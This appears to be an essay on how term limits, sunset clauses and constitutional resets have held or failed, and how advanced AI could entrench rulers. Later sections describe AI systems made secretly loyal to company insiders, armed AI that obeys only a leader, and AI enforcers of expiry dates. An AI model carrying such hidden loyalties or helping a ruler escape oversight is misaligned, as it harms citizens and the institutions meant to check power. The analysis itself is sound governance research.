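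In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes sought a constitutional amendment that would let him run again. He had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After the Senate passed the amendment, protesters burned part of the Congress building. The Catholic Church also opposed the amendment, and Cartes abandoned it. In Malawi in 2002, an amendment to abolish presidential term limits failed by three votes after eight members of the president's party voted against it. A milder version then failed in committee because churches, business people and foreign donors had joined the opposition.

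Protests seem to succeed mainly when they persuade legislators, party allies or soldiers to stop supporting the president. In Burkina Faso in 2014, the army forced President Blaise Compaoré to resign after crowds burned the parliament building. In Burundi in 2015, security forces shot dead dozens of people protesting Pierre Nkurunziza's run for a third term, and he stayed in office.

Party leaders can also enforce term limits without mass protests, because they want their own turn in office. They stopped presidents in Zambia and Nigeria from staying for a third term, and Grothe and Vaughan credit members of the ruling coalition with keeping Indonesia's Joko Widodo from seeking one in 2024.

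Colombia's constitutional court was the only court in the survey that halted an attempt to evade term limits. In 2010 it struck down a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, whose approval rating had reached 90 per cent by some accounts, and he stepped down. When Niger's constitutional court tried to block a referendum in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja replaced the judges and held it anyway, but soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Senegal's constitutional court blocked President Macky Sall from postponing an election in 2024, but *Holding the Line*, by NDI, an American institute that supports democracy abroad, says that massive public opposition had made the court more determined.

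Soldiers are the least dependable enforcers because they can keep power for themselves. Chad's military government abolished presidential term limits in October 2025. In Honduras, the army removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 on suspicion that he wanted to extend his term, and less than six years later the supreme court abolished the term limit.

Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after a break than one that bars them permanently, and that the break gives their rivals time to grow stronger. The break helps rivals only if the successor is independent. Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency on time in 2008, ran the country as prime minister under a president he controlled, and returned to the presidency in 2012.

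### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic gave a dictator sweeping powers in an emergency but limited him to six months. A consul, one of the two chief magistrates, named the dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator was supposed to resign as soon as he had dealt with the emergency. Romans named several dozen dictators in the three centuries before 202 BC. The surviving histories, mostly written much later, report hardly any who tried to stay on.

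A Roman dictator who wanted to stay past his term had little means of doing so. The consuls remained in office, his soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home after the campaign, and he would soon have to live among senators who might hold power over him. By the first century BC, long foreign wars had produced armies of poorer men who relied on their general for plunder and land. Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome with such an army and in 82 BC became dictator with no time limit, though he later resigned by choice. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC and then for about a year. He next received it for ten years, and then for life early in 44 BC, a few weeks before senators stabbed him to death.

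The six-month limit had worked until soldiers came to depend on one man instead of the state. He could then have the limit changed, and his rivals had no lawful way left to remove him.

### Emergencies that renew every year

The United States put a time limit on emergency powers in 1976. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the government watchdog POGO, lists three safeguards in the law. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature and would consider doing so every six months.

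President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts. The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 emergencies now in force, though other tallies differ.

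The president holds the emergency powers and also decides whether to renew them, which weakens the advantage that automatic expiry should give to those who want the emergency to end. Renewal takes only a short notice once a year, and missing the deadline does not necessarily end an emergency for good. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a separate Iran emergency from 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the president then continued it.

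The other safeguards weakened too. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. It voted to end President Trump's border emergency in 2019 but could not override his veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, adds that judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question outside their authority. They have been more willing to limit how a president uses emergency powers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under them.

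Reformers in Congress have proposed ending a new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approve it. Their bills would keep expiry as the default but move the decision to extend an emergency from the president, who benefits from it, to Congress.

### Rulers who need fewer people

In all these cases, a limit held when the ruler depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could reduce that dependence. A ruler whose AI systems did the work and the fighting would lose much of the motive that Babylonian kings had for cancelling debts. The ruler would not have to worry about taxpayers either if most of the state's income came from AI companies or data centres it owned.

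Oil states are a partial test of this idea, since their governments can live on oil revenue. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, perhaps because their rulers taxed people less and so faced fewer demands. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) disputed this. It followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that rising oil income made them more authoritarian. But even an oil-rich government needs people to serve in its army and police, so oil reduces its dependence on its citizens much less than AI might.

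AI could also help rulers avoid misjudging how people feel, the mistake that defeated most of the presidents who failed. A ruler who could analyse everyone's messages would know which amendments were safe to propose and who was likely to organize against them. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill similarly argues that better forecasting would make leaders less likely to lose power through error.

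Citizens could also use AI to expose a rigged referendum or coordinate a protest much faster than Malawi's churches and students could in 2002. This would help most while the government still relied on people who might change sides. Once it had enough machines that would obey it, better organization might make protests larger without making them more effective.

### Terms that depend on death

Jefferson ended a constitution's term when half the adults alive at its adoption had died, which takes about 30 years at current American death rates. Suppose medicine ended ageing, and adults of every age died at a rate of one in 1,000 a year, roughly the rate for Americans in their early twenties. Half would still be alive after

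ln 2/0.001 ≈ 693 years.

Jefferson's rule counts deaths, so the term would never end if nobody died. Even then, newcomers would outnumber the original adults after about 70 years if the population grew by 1 per cent a year. A society with very long lives would therefore have to use a calendar date or some other measure of change.

Death also limits how long a ruler can stay in power, and unlike a term limit, it cannot be repealed. Uganda abolished presidential term limits in 2005 and its age limit in 2017, which left President Yoweri Museveni's lifespan as one of the few remaining limits on his rule. In 1986 he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Paul Biya of Cameroon is 93 and has ruled for more than 40 years. Anders Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would give the average dictator only four more years, but that average is a poor guide to rulers like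 these because it includes the many who lose power early.

MacAskill notes that digital minds could remove this limit. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. There would then be no succession and no party faction waiting to take power.

A long life might, however, make a ruler more willing to take a break from office, though evading a term limit could still be his better choice. Suppose a president must spend ten years out of power after each ten-year term, and would lose power for good if he tried to evade the limit and failed. If he expects to live twelve more years, obeying gives him at most two of them in office, so he does better to evade the limit if his chance of success is above one in six. If he expects to live for many centuries, he could hold office for about half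 of that time by obeying, so evading the limit is better only if his chance of success is above one-half. Two-thirds of the attempts in the survey succeeded, which is above both thresholds, and the thresholds would be lower if he were not certain to win every time he was allowed to return.

### Voters designed to approve

A scheduled vote on a constitution tests consent only if people might reject the constitution. MacAskill expects that most new minds after AGI will be AIs whose preferences their makers choose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the people of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because its rulers would have designed them to. If they were asked every ten years whether to call a constitutional convention, in a secret ballot with an honest count, they could vote to keep the existing constitution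 every time.

Rulers could gain a majority by adding loyal AI voters, without redesigning everyone. If 40 million of a country's 100 million voters supported the government, just over 20 million AI voters who always supported it would be enough. The government could add them quickly, since it can copy an AI far faster than people can raise a child.

All societies shape their children's opinions, and we still count the votes of people whose schools taught them to admire their constitution. But schooling often fails, and the children who reject what they learn can change the country over time. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new minds forming their views without too much interference, in the way that younger scientists replace older ones who never accept a new theory. If each generation could make the next one's values permanent, this source of change would disappear. Adults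 might also choose to make their own religious or political beliefs unshakeable, and a reset could not make them reconsider.

Letting only humans vote would permanently exclude AIs that might deserve a say, and it would do nothing about designed children. A better rule might stop a government, or a company that depends on it, from setting the political views of anyone who will vote on the government's renewal. Inspectors would need to examine how developers had trained each model and distinguish a preference for this government from broad values such as honesty, which developers would have good reason to instil.

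### Why a reset in year 20 can come too late

Even a reset with a fixed date can come too late if leaders reach lock-in escape velocity, which means they use each secure period to gain another twice as long. Suppose a new world government adopts a constitution that requires a convention in year 20, with power to replace the leaders. At first the leaders rely on human judges and soldiers, whose loyalty they can count on for about ten years. During that time they replace these judges and soldiers with AI systems that answer only to the leaders, filling half the posts by year 5 and all of them by year 10. This secures the leaders until year 30, ten years after the convention is due.

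When the convention meets in year 20, nobody is left to enforce its decisions against the leaders. They may allow it to meet because they can ignore it or choose its delegates. A convention in year 5 could still have turned to half the human judges and soldiers. Later conventions would do no better, since the leaders' second period of security runs to year 30 and their third to year 70.

The expiry date in Germany's Enabling Act came too late to bind Hitler's government. The Act, passed in March 1933, let his cabinet make laws without parliament until 1 April 1937. Within four months the government had banned or dissolved every party except the Nazis. A parliament made up of Nazis and their guests renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

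President Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan extended his rule in increasingly long steps, much as Caesar did as dictator. The peace agreement that ended the country's civil war in 1997 allowed a president one seven-year term, so his would have ended in 2006. A referendum in 2003 let him stay until 2020, and another in 2016 removed the limit.

But a leader who evades a limit once may fail the next time. Uribe amended Colombia's constitution to win a second term and then failed to get a third. In the survey, attempts to evade a limit failed a third of the time. If leaders faced that risk at every step, their chance of completing ten steps would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, it would be about 60 per cent. The theory depends on AI making failure much rarer than it has been for human presidents, which is plausible if AI replaces the people who caused those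 failures.

Leaders could also begin this process without planning to rule for ever. Finnveden and his colleagues argue in their Forethought paper that leaders would not need to commit all the resources for permanent stability at the outset, have all the technology ready or even know which values they wanted to preserve. They add that AI could speed up political change so much that leaders would need far more stable institutions just to remain safe for a normal lifetime. Once leaders had built those institutions, making them last many times longer might take few extra resources.

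Opponents who expect a measure to be extended repeatedly will resist even its first short term. A commenter on MacAskill's proposal for a one-month pause in AI development worried that people who feared a very long pause would reject a short one for this reason. Out of the same distrust, opponents could block a temporary grant of emergency powers even if the government intended to give them up.

A reset could instead depend on how far the change had gone. For example, the constitution could require a convention before AI systems filled more than a quarter of police and military posts, whatever the year. Leaders would try to hide the true number or argue about what counts as a post, but outsiders could check that number more easily than they could judge whether leaders were becoming too secure. The convention would also meet while most of the force was still human.

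### AI as the enforcer of expiry

AI could keep a dictator in power, but it might also enforce an expiry date more reliably than people ever have, for instance by removing a president whose term has ended. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build institutions that can be changed only through endorsed processes, including moral reflection and voting. Their examples of goals that an AI could preserve include ensuring that people make future decisions democratically.

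In 1689, the English Parliament used an expiry date to control the army. After replacing James II, who had kept a large army without its consent, Parliament passed a Mutiny Act that let military courts punish deserters and mutineers but expired after a few months. It then renewed the Act almost every year. Without the Act, a king had no secure legal means of disciplining soldiers in peacetime, so he had to keep calling Parliament. The equivalent law today needs a new Act every five years.

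An expiry date could be built into armed AI, so that police and military systems would accept a president's orders only until the end of the term. After that, they would require proof of a valid election, which several independent systems could check. If the election failed, they would take orders from a caretaker with narrow powers, which would avoid the interregnum Madison feared. Citizens would not have to risk their lives in street protests, and the president could not dismiss the systems as Tandja dismissed Niger's judges.

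Such a system might also make leaders more willing to leave office. Some presidents stay because they fear prison or revenge. Versteeg and colleagues cite research by Alexandre Debs that leaders step down more readily if they expect good treatment afterwards. A new government can break a promise of safety, but an AI that both sides trusted could protect a former leader for the agreed period.

The record of term limits shows a weakness in this plan. None of the 60 attempts involved openly ignoring the constitution, so an AI that enforced the exact text would have permitted many of them. It would have checked Rwanda's petitions, the votes in parliament and the referendum, and then obeyed Kagame. To stop him, it would have needed to judge whether Rwandans could oppose him freely, which would have given it the power of a supreme court. If it instead refused every amendment to the limit, it would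 protect a rule that later generations might have good reason to change.

A narrower rule could avoid most of this problem by delaying any change to a term limit until the current leader has left office for good. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to the pay of members of Congress until after an election. In the survey, 54 of the 60 attempts were made to benefit the president in office, so such a rule would cover most of them without asking an AI to judge anyone's motives. A president could still install a loyal successor, but only two of the six who tried this succeeded.

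### Who can change the enforcer

The government will sometimes have to alter an AI that enforces expiry dates, at least to repair security flaws and teach it about new weapons. Anyone who can make these changes can also remove the expiry date. If the president controls the updates, the limit binds him no more than a court whose judges he can replace. If nobody can make changes, any error in the original training becomes permanent.

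The usual answer is to divide the power to make changes among several bodies. Suppose there are five and four must approve any change. If a president has an even chance of controlling each body, independently of the others, he controls at least four about 19 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to approve lowers this to 3 per cent. But if each body has a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary change, requiring all five also lowers the chance that it passes from 92 per cent to 59 per cent. Presidents who evaded term limits often controlled both the legislature and the courts, so the assumption of independence is optimistic.

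The developer is another risk. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that people inside an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. Dividing the keys would not help if the systems had this loyalty from the start, so outsiders would have to inspect the training as well as the updates.

An enforcer that never expires would become the most entrenched institution of all, but one that does expire needs something else to remove it. Three AI systems from different developers could serve overlapping nine-year terms, with one replaced every three years and the other two enforcing its departure. Each new system could learn from recent events, and no single model's values would last for centuries. The three would still have to differ enough that the same argument or hidden flaw did not affect them all.

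An AI would find it harder to recognize legitimate change that comes from moral reflection than from a vote. Finnveden and colleagues list possible warning signs that an AI's values have drifted, including that it endorses options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. But a person who turned against slavery after learning a great deal about it would show the same sign. An AI enforcer would prevent moral progress if it treated every such change as a fault, and would be easy to manipulate if it accepted them all. Replacing the enforcer regularly, and leaving moral questions to voters whose views nobody had designed, would at least avoid relying on one mind's judgement.

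### Protections to exempt from a reset

A reset might also let in people who would never allow another. MacAskill points out that leaders could think it reckless not to entrench their values, since fascists might otherwise take over one day. This argument is convenient for anyone in power, but the danger is real. Suppose a society reopens its whole constitution every 20 years, and each time there is a 2 per cent chance that a faction wins and makes its own rule permanent. Over 1,000 years there would be 50 resets, and the chance that one of them ended this way would be

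1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Never reopening anything is no safer, because the society would then certainly keep whatever mistakes it started with. If exempting a few protections cut the risk at each reset from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the risk over 1,000 years would fall to about 10 per cent.

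The best candidates for exemption are the rules that make the next reset possible. They include free elections, the freedom to criticize the government and organize against it, the date of the next review, and the ban on any one person controlling all the armed AI. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazi dictatorship, takes this approach by forbidding any amendment that would affect certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy. Rights to property, offices and the resources of space do not meet this test, because people could still hold the next review if the current holders lost these rights.

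Those in power would try to present their privileges as essential protections. Defenders of Old Sarum, sincerely or not, described it as part of a balanced constitution. A short list of exempt rules, fixed at the start, would leave less room for this than a general exemption for "fundamental" rules, although the drafters could still be wrong about what belongs on it.

### The devices in an order built on AI

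How each planned reset would work in such an order depends mostly on who could make the ruler accept it.

| Device | Trigger | Default | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal decree | The ruler's choice, with less reason to make it | Old claims continue | The ruler's own AI, which would not act against the ruler |
| Fixed calendar | A known date, which may come too late | Old claims end | Courts, if armed AI obeys them over the ruler |
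| Convention question | A date and a vote, which designed voters could decide | The constitution continues | Whoever runs the vote and the convention |
| Sunset clause | A known date or a measured threshold | The law or power ends | AI that stops obeying expired orders |
| Scheduled review | A date or a measured threshold | Usually, the rule continues | None, unless failure to act has a penalty |

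A reset by decree would be the easiest to carry out. A ruler with loyal AI could cancel every debt in a day and detect any lender who tried to collect. Such a decree could be useful against landlords, companies or officials who had grown too powerful, but it would not weaken the ruler's own position.

Among these devices, a sunset clause on the command of armed AI would do the most to limit the ruler directly, because the power would end if nobody renewed it. It would also be the most dangerous to get wrong, since a failed renewal could leave a country undefended. The caretaker would therefore need enough authority to repel an attack, but no power to extend its own term or change the systems that enforce the expiry. Legislators would have to require all this before the government bought the machines, because afterwards they would be asking a ruler who no longer needed legislators to accept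 a limit.
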